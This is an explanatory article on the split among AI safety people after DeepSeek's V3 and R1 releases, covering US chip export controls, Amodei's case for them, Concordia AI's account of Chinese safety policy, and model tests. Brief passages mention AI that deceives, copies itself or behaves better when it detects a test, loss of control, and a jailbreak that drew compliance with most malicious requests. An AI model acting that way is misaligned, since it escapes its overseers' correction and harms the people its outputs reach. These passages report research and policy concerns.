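# How AI safety researchers split over DeepSeek: tighter chip controls or cooperation with China

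## DeepSeek's models, the US chip rules and the two camps

DeepSeek is a Chinese company in Hangzhou that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In January 2025 it released a model called R1 that came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming, although the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The release intensified a disagreement within AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing catastrophic harm. Some people in the field concluded that the United States should tighten its chip rules. Others stressed that China was now too important to exclude and that the two countries had to work together on the risks.

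### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released two important models within about a month, and the less famous one, V3, contained most of the new engineering. V3, released in December 2024, is a "mixture of experts", a model with many sub-networks that uses only a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This saves a great deal of computation, but if the model keeps sending tokens to the same few experts, the chips that run the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that affects only which experts receive a token. After each training step, the software slightly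 lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones.

DeepSeek also saved memory and computing time. While writing an answer, a language model stores intermediate results for all the earlier text, and V3 compresses these into much shorter lists of numbers. DeepSeek did part of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory than the usual 16-bit ones, and scheduled most data transfers between chips to happen while the chips were calculating.

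The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Including the later stages, training took 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out all earlier research and trial runs.

R1, a reasoning model, followed on January 20, 2025. It writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 had done since the previous September. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek built it. The company started with the base version of V3 and gave it problems with checkable answers. The training rewarded correct final answers in the right format, but it didn't constrain the reasoning or provide human-written examples to copy. On the 2024 problems of the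 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The output of this first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so the team added example conversations and further rounds of training to produce R1.

DeepSeek (2025) announced that R1 performed on a par with o1 and released it as an open-weight model, so anyone could download its parameters, alter them and sell the result. The open release mattered as much for AI safety as the test scores did. Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but acknowledged that further training by users could undo its protections.

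Financial markets had paid little attention to V3, but on January 27, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss in US history, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called the fall "baffling" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He thought V3 was the real innovation and R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done. He suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first such model to show users its reasoning.

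### What AI chips do and why the United States can restrict them

During training, a model predicts the next token in a text, and software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly. V3 repeated this process over trillions of tokens. When someone uses the model, each token of its answer requires another pass through the parameters. Training and use both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips suit this work because they perform enormous numbers of calculations at once, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. People in the field call the chips and the computing time together "compute".

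Amodei describes the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, as less efficient for training and more efficient for generating answers. A rule aimed at training can therefore leave a company with plenty of chips for serving its customers.

The United States has this leverage because so few companies can make the chips. Nvidia, the leading designer, is American. Manufacturing the chips takes some of the world's most sophisticated equipment, and ABC News notes that they also need a special high-bandwidth memory that is scarce. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US government can also require a license for certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can fall under American rules even if it never enters the United States.

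### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad chip rules on October 7, 2022. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out license requirements for advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and anything bound for a Chinese supercomputer. License applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial" if the factories made chips beyond set thresholds, such as logic chips of the 14- or 16-nanometer generation or finer. The rules also limited the help that Americans could give such factories. BIS justified the rules by citing China's military modernization, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance of its own citizens. The announcement did not mention the danger that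 AI might escape human control, so people in AI safety who support the controls took up a policy that the government had adopted for other reasons.

Nvidia's H100, then its best chip, was off limits to China from its release, but the H800 was not, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. In October 2023 BIS extended the ban to the H800. Amodei thought DeepSeek's H800s had probably reached China before then. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* says that American companies then had to apply for a license or reduce a chip's performance before shipping it. Nvidia could still sell the H20, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 and H800.

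In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licensing and put controls on the parameters of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

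Policy on individual chips changed direction more than once. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On December 8, 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a stronger Hopper chip, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) calls the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI chip. A January 2026 BIS rule put the decision into effect. Under the rule, officials would judge each application for the H200 and similar chips on its merits instead of presuming a refusal, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, then pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter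 cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, but on November 17, 2026, it told analysts that its forecast no longer included any such sales. It had stopped shipping the products even though it had US permission, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

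Two days earlier BIS (2026) had announced a rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19. Until then a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent time on one in another country. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers already doing such business have 90 days to obtain a license, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts many American-owned customers. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule as well.

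In early December 2026, Nvidia is not shipping Hopper chips to China, and the United States is trying to control who rents them elsewhere. Nvidia has promised to make the firms that rent out its chips verify who and where their users are, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). On December 3, a Senate committee questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling into China. BIS is taking public comments on the remote-access rule until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

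### The two camps

Export-control advocates in AI safety, whom the press often calls hawks, want tighter chip rules. Amodei is the most prominent of them. His essay on DeepSeek, published within days of the market fall, argues that well-enforced controls will decide whether China can build AI that outdoes almost all humans at almost everything. At the time he wanted the H20 added to the ban. In a July 2026 letter, which *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026) quotes at length, he called for an end to all American chip sales to China. He described two "nightmare scenarios". In one, the Chinese government uses superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or to repress its own people. In the other, powerful models carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, perhaps because their goals have gone wrong. He argued that cutting off chips would block the first directly, and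 would help with the second because companies beyond the reach of US law would train fewer powerful models.

Cooperation advocates put joint US–China work on AI risks first. One of their main voices is Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that reports in English on Chinese safety research. Another is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings where senior Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, agree on joint statements. Advocates reason that a model that escapes control, or helps someone make a pathogen, endangers people everywhere, whichever country built it, so people in each country gain when the other's laboratories become more careful.

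Many cooperation advocates take no public position on chips, so they should not be counted as opponents of export controls. A separate case against the controls does not depend on any view about AI catastrophe. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), for example, argues that the rules may be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use compute more efficiently, while costing American companies sales.

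Both camps expect AI far more capable than today's and think it could end in catastrophe, views that most politicians would find strange. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He worries first that this "country of geniuses" might be hostile, then that terrorists might use it or dictators might control it. Most of these worries would be familiar to the scientists at IDAIS.

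The camps disagree about how to view China now that it has nearly caught up. Those who mainly fear that a government will use AI to dominate others see China as a rival and want the American lead to be as long as possible. Those who mainly fear that nobody will be able to control the systems take less comfort in a long lead, because the country in second place can still cause a disaster. They see China as a partner whose agreement any lasting safety arrangement needs. Most people in the field hold both fears to some degree, and much of the dispute is about which deserves more weight.

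The camps overlap. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees with Amodei about export controls in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, but does not believe that "an aggressively adversarial framing" leads to good outcomes. He is also more worried about AI than Amodei, and criticizes him for treating the race to build advanced AI as inevitable. A person can thus want fewer chips in China and also want American companies to slow down. Amodei is milder than the word "hawk" suggests. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and that China should share in the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

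Each side has its own interests. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek for customers, and rules that deprive Chinese companies of compute weaken its competitors. It has also accused several Chinese laboratories of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting open-weight models banned to protect its business, but Amodei replied in the July letter that the company had never asked for such a ban. His position on chips also conflicts with one of Anthropic's business interests, since Nvidia, which would lose the sales, is one of its strategic partners.

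Concordia AI works in Beijing, under the government whose policies it describes, and needs good relations with Chinese officials and companies to do its work. This gives it access that few foreign researchers have, but also a reason to be careful with criticism. Because it exists to promote cooperation, it also has something to gain from finding that China is a willing partner.

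## The case for tighter controls: cost trends, chip counts and later measurements

Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* to dispute a conclusion many commentators drew from R1's release, that a Chinese company with little money and few chips had matched American companies that spent billions, and that the chip rules had therefore failed. He argued that V3 cost about what people in the industry should have expected, that DeepSeek had plenty of chips, and that the number of chips a country could get would matter even more in 2026 and 2027. That forecast can now be compared with nearly two years of data.

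### Why cheaper training does not mean fewer chips

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as developers put more compute into training them. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance for less money. If a new method doubles efficiency, the model that solves 40% of the tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the factor was about 4, partly because progress had sped up and partly because he now counted hardware too. Smarter models are worth so much to companies that they spend the savings, and usually more, on training a better one, so they don't buy fewer chips.

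In 2024 companies began adding reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that turned V3 into R1, as a second stage. When R1 came out, everyone was still spending little on this stage, and going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. For a while, any company with a strong base model could build a good reasoning model cheaply. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, as companies raised their spending on the stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

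### The price of V3

If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, a model of a given quality should cost a quarter as much after twelve months. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, which halves the expected cost again. A model that cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier was therefore on trend.

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he compared it with, had cost "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost $40 million, a figure assumed here for illustration, it cost about 6.7 times as much as V3. That is less than the eightfold saving expected from the trend, which fits his verdict that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". The ratio would be 3.3 at $20 million and 8.3 at $50 million. All three ratios are far below the several hundred that people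 got by comparing $6 million with "billions".

The calculation is rough. By Amodei's own dates, V3 came seven to ten months after the American models it resembled, but he rounded this up to a year, which favors his conclusion. Over seven to ten months, his rate gives an expected saving of 4.5 to 6.3 times, less than 6.7. The rate is also a guess, and a lower one would make V3 look more impressive. DeepSeek may therefore have done somewhat better than the trend, though not by enough to change the economics of AI.

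### From 50,000 chips to a million

Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Hopper chips worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American AI companies had at most two to three times as many. V3's main training run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of DeepSeek's reported total. AI companies also need chips for experiments, failed runs and larger models that are not yet ready.

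The count came from the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis. Soon after the essay, Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the count included about 10,000 H100s, and that they must have reached DeepSeek through smugglers or a shell company abroad. Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the export rules.

If 50,000 chips cost about $1 billion, a million cost about $20 billion. Amodei thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might also be too bulky to move in secret. He also thought the controls had not been designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. DeepSeek's success with 50,000 chips was therefore weak evidence of whether the controls could stop a purchase 20 times larger.

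### A world with one AI power or two

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought that building it would take millions of chips. Several American companies would have that many. If China did too, both countries would have very powerful AI, which he called a bipolar world. He feared that China could then put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. This unipolar world might last, because AI systems can help build better ones, so a temporary lead could grow. Amodei thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China, and so considered them the most important factor in determining which world resulted.

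In the interview he also argued for controls on AI safety grounds. If the two countries are level, neither can slow down to make its systems safe without falling behind. With a two-year lead, which he considered the largest feasible, American companies could perhaps spend six months of it on safety. Controls lengthen the lead without requiring those companies to go faster and leave themselves less time to be careful.

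The argument depends heavily on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the decisive period to end by 2030. Someone who expects powerful AI in the 2040s could accept his arithmetic and still oppose the controls, on the grounds that they give China a reason to build a strong chip industry before the chips matter most.

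### Objections to the argument

Brookings argues that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient, and that once China can make leading chips of its own, it will have both the hardware and the better methods. Amodei instead attributed the efficiency to DeepSeek having very talented engineers and not many fewer resources than its American competitors. The Brookings argument does fit at least one piece of engineering. Nvidia had slowed the links between H800 chips to comply with the 2022 rules, and DeepSeek's careful scheduling of data transfers helped it get around this. But DeepSeek published its methods, and Amodei expected American companies to apply them on much larger clusters.

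Anthropic returned to this objection in its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, arguing that efficient methods multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it. Finding them also takes many experiments, so the companies with the most chips should find more of them. This is plausible, but a shortage might still make engineers look harder.

Amodei's essay also contains some tension, since he wrote both that DeepSeek was not much more constrained than American companies and that the controls were working. He reconciled the two claims by predicting in a footnote that the gap between American and Chinese clusters would "grow greatly" with the next generation because of export controls.

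Some readers worried that if the first very powerful model appeared in 2026 or 2027, Chinese spies might copy its parameters almost at once. One reply is that China would still lack the chips to run it for millions of users or to put millions of copies to work. Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping a model from state hackers for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible with help from the US government. He thought a thief could run the stolen model fairly easily but would find it much harder to develop the next one from it. Chip controls therefore limit what China could do with a stolen model, but laboratories still need good security.

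### Chip production since 2025

Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents". They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match the high case in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. For that case, McGuire generously assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. His middle case assumed half as many chips, which put Huawei's compute at under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

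In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia would make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's total would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. The 1.5 million chips fall halfway between McGuire's two cases. Epoch AI's figure for 2025, 800,000 chips, equals the number that McGuire had treated as very aggressive. Huawei has therefore made more chips than McGuire thought likely, but Nvidia is so far ahead that this hardly affects the comparison.

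Estimates of Huawei's production have varied widely. The Wire China reported that Nvidia told the US government Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025, while the Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. Nvidia had a commercial reason to make Huawei look strong, since that weakens the case for keeping Nvidia out of China. Nevertheless, Epoch AI's numbers are closer to Nvidia's figure than to the Commerce Department's.

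The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the part of the chip that does the calculating. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has been using up stockpiles of Korean memory along with smuggled supplies, and with Chinese-made memory alone its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has also put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei likewise took the lack of any notable Huawei cluster outside China as a sign of shortage.

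Among the later measurements, these figures give the best support for the controls, because the restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment directly affect Huawei. But they cover only what two companies make, leaving out other Chinese chip designers, Nvidia chips already in China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, all of which make China's position better than 4% suggests. They also leave out Google's and Amazon's own chips, which make China's relative position worse.

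In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the computing power installed at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw, and then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

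The size of the largest site matters for training a single huge model, but it is a poor guide to a country's total computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. In autumn 2026 Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gave a ratio of roughly 7 to 1, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gave 9 to 1. The three ratios may not measure the same thing, so they suggest a growing American advantage but don't prove it.

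Amodei's threshold of "millions of chips" has held up less well than his prediction of a growing gap. Cottier and Bye cite estimates that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026. If the threshold meant any AI chips, China has reached it or soon will, partly with foreign components that Huawei obtained despite the controls. But these chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and Colossus 2 alone now has the equivalent of more than a million H100s. The ratio of US to Chinese computing power is a better test of his argument than any fixed number of chips.

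### The gap between the models

American companies have kept their lead in models, but it hasn't clearly grown. In January 2025 Amodei compared V3 with American models seven to ten months older. In November Wang put the gap at six to nine months. In April 2026 Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that the best Chinese models lagged by "several months or more", and Anthropic's paper says "at least several months". Stanford researchers quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* wrote that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", though they also counted measures such as research papers and citations.

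The chip gap looks close to Amodei's unipolar world, but the models look closer to his bipolar one. This is awkward for his case, because he expected the crossover point to end quickly and the companies with the most chips to pull away.

Measuring the gap in months can miss important differences. If progress speeds up, a six-month lag means a larger difference in ability than before. Comparisons of public models also exclude those that companies hold back, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026. Parrack argues that a lead of a few months in research understates the American advantage. As AI systems take over more of the research and other work, a country with nine times the compute can run many more of them.

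### Smuggling, rented chips and distillation

Anthropic says the gap is small because Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Its paper cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. That is well above the $1 billion that Amodei thought smugglers could hide. But the authorities did notice, and the charges alone don't prove that the diversion happened. The paper also cites US government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips banned from sale to China.

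Renting chips may be the bigger route. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which was legal at the time. In 2025 Amodei was less worried about renting than about sales, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer at once, but he said that large-scale renting, at least, would eventually have to stop. McGuire's and Epoch AI's estimates don't include this compute, and a map of data centers would show it in the host country instead of China.

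Distillation is another way around the chip shortage, because a company that trains on an American model's answers avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce them. In January 2025, Amodei took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models. Anthropic's paper describes Chinese laboratories opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this, and it cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, but its evidence still makes it likely that distillation happens on a large scale. The evidence doesn't show how many months distillation saves.

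These workarounds could explain why the models stayed close while the chip gap grew. But the explanation is hard to refute, because advocates can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame the loopholes if they keep up. The remote-access rule of November 2026 offers a better test. If rented American chips have been keeping Alibaba and ByteDance close to the frontier, and the government enforces the rule well, their models should fall further behind over the next year or two.

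### DeepSeek moves toward Huawei

An earlier report, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, found that DeepSeek still answered most users' requests on Western hardware and that using Huawei's chips had delayed training of its next model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December 2026 DeepSeek was serving many users of its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that it published the code for doing so. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.

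Both sides can cite Shan and Patel, who write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". That suggests the controls constrain it, but Shan and Patel also describe DeepSeek's engineers making Huawei's chips more useful to everyone, which is the Brookings objection applied to hardware. Serving users is easier than training a frontier model, however. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* still treats the claim's plausibility as an open question.

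Beijing is also responsible for part of the shortage. It has told Chinese technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only overseas, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. In 2025, McGuire thought China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

### China without the controls

Any estimate of how much compute China would have had if the United States had never restricted chips is rough. McGuire notes that China used to provide 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. If China still bought a fifth of Nvidia's compute, it would get about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly five times what Huawei is making. That is probably too high, since Beijing would still favor domestic chips and Chinese companies might not have the money. Still, the estimate suggests that the controls have deprived China of a great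 deal of compute, even after allowing for smuggling.

The effect of limited money is the hardest to separate from that of the controls. Chan told Congress that Chinese laboratories lacked compute because of both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. From similar figures, McGuire concludes that Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot buy the chips. Both explanations could be true, and spending totals alone aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributes.

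Perhaps the best evidence comes from Chinese companies, which have little reason to flatter American policy, although they would like to buy the chips. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes Chinese executives speaking openly about a compute gap with the United States. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the likely effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model.

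## The case that China takes safety seriously: surveys of its institutions and tests of its models

Export-control advocates ask how much compute China can get, while cooperation advocates are more interested in what Chinese institutions are doing to make AI safe, which they think many Americans underestimate. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (2025), a Time article, Concordia AI's founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, criticized the argument that China doesn't care about AI safety, so American rules would only help China win. He found this reasoning common in Washington and the technology industry.

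### What Tse and Ng argue

Tse's evidence is mostly about the Chinese state. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen most senior officials, and warned of "unprecedented" risks. It was the Politburo's first meeting devoted to AI since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. China's national emergency plan now covers AI safety as well as pandemics and cyberattacks. In the first half of 2025 China issued more national AI standards than in the previous three years combined, and regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules.

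The removals suggest that regulators enforce their rules, but the rules have little to do with catastrophe. Kwan Yee Ng, a researcher at Concordia AI, acknowledged in a talk, *AI Policy in China* (2024), that regulators had so far concentrated on social stability and data security. But Ng thought they had built tools they could use against other dangers. Developers already had to register their models and assess their safety. If officials began to worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, they could add that risk to the assessment. Ng's argument is about what China could do quickly, and it is more cautious than Tse's.

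Ng doesn't mention chip controls in the talk, but Tse discussed them in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025. He said the Chinese industry saw them as an attempt to hold back China's technology and keep the United States dominant. He added that they deprive ordinary people of useful services such as AI medical diagnosis, and that the resentment they cause is perhaps one of the biggest obstacles to working together on shared risks. But he didn't recommend dropping them. He wanted countries to agree on red lines for dangerous capabilities, share test results that could give early warning, and plan what to do if a model crosses a line.

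### From binding rules to voluntary standards

Concordia AI presents its evidence in its report series *State of AI Safety in China*, which covers government policy, technical research, diplomacy, company practices, and expert and public opinion. The 2025 edition draws on published papers, existing opinion surveys and what developers disclose about their methods. Concordia AI also advises Chinese companies and helps write national standards, so the reports partly describe its own work.

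The strictest policies are binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, enforced mostly by the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to Tse, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first test the model for 31 types of risk listed in a national standard. At least 96% of the model's answers to a set of test questions must be acceptable to the authorities. The company also gives test accounts to the regulator's provincial office, and approval may take several rounds of comments and retraining. By autumn 2025 companies had filed more than 500 systems. Models used only for internal research or sold only to other businesses are exempt.

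Local governments add their own policies, most of them meant to promote AI. Catastrophic risks appear in the least binding documents, which are voluntary standards and guidance. The most important source of these is TC260, an official committee that sets technical standards. In February 2024 it told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The first draft of the national standard based on that document left these risks out, as Ng noted, but TC260 discussed them at length in a separate governance framework that September. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern in the framework's second version about people abusing open-weight models and about loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

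TC260's second version also recommends filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, but Tse said he knew of no binding regulation that required this. China therefore has strict rules for chatbots and detailed thinking about catastrophic risks, but in 2025 the rules did not yet cover those risks. A national AI law could have extended the rules to those risks, but the government's 2025 legislative plans did not make one a priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

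### Research and company promises

Chinese safety research has grown quickly. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month on frontier AI safety. It counted about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia's 2025 survey identified 31 groups that had published several such papers, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Paper counts don't measure quality, but Chinese teams study topics similar to those of Western researchers, such as whether models can copy themselves and whether they behave better when they detect a test.

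Companies have been slower. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments that included testing models for dangerous behavior. In 2025, however, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published safety evaluation results. Asked why DeepSeek's R1 had so few protections against questions about biological weapons, Tse said in part that developers use the standard methods, such as filtering training data and training models to refuse harmful requests, but aim them mainly at the 31 risks that regulators check. He added that complying with those rules leaves companies less willing to take on extra safety work. He also credited DeepSeek with publishing a frank safety assessment in its *Nature* paper on R1.

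The July 2026 edition covers the year to June 2026 and comes with a searchable database of papers and research groups. The clearest change is an increase in research, and companies also disclosed somewhat more than before. After visiting China that month, The Cognitive Revolution's host, Nathan Labenz, reported in *Nathan Goes to China* that five of ten companies published safety evaluations. But the Chinese companies that had signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 still hadn't published the risk frameworks they had promised. Labenz's best guess was that companies and officials both see standard-setting as the government's job. That would explain the missing frameworks, but it would leave nobody clearly responsible for catastrophic risks, since the binding rules barely mention them.

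SemiAnalysis counted model releases instead of companies and got a much lower figure. It found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, and only nine models had results out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The SemiAnalysis count includes older models released before most people worried about such tests, but counting companies gives full credit to any that published once. Neither count includes tests that companies kept private.

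### CnAISDA

China's nearest equivalent to a national AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 around the AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name describes it more accurately, as a research network. It links existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. CnAISDA can bring Chinese experts together, represent them abroad and draw on its members' research, but it can't write regulations or stop a company from releasing a model. The American and British institutes can't block releases either, but they are government bodies with their own staff to test models.

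The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, saw CnAISDA as important evidence that Chinese experts were talking more concretely about catastrophic risks, but its researchers doubted that the association had much influence at home. Ministries and regulators hold the powers over AI companies, and since R1's success the government had put more emphasis on AI for economic growth. The researchers suggested watching that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai for signs of official support. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, but a prominent place at a conference held partly for foreign visitors is weak evidence of power over domestic policy. In October, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, still saw obstacles to turning the association's ambition into influence.

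### Tests of Chinese models

To find out whether a model will help someone plan an attack, testers send it dangerous requests and count how often it complies. A survey of policy cannot establish this.

CAISI, the US government's testing body, published the best-known comparison in September 2025. It used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of phrasing requests to get around safety training. R1-0528, an update of R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American reference models complied with 8%. CAISI isn't a neutral party, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. Testing a single technique can also exaggerate the gap if American companies have trained their models to resist it. Still, R1-0528 had almost no defense against a widely known method.

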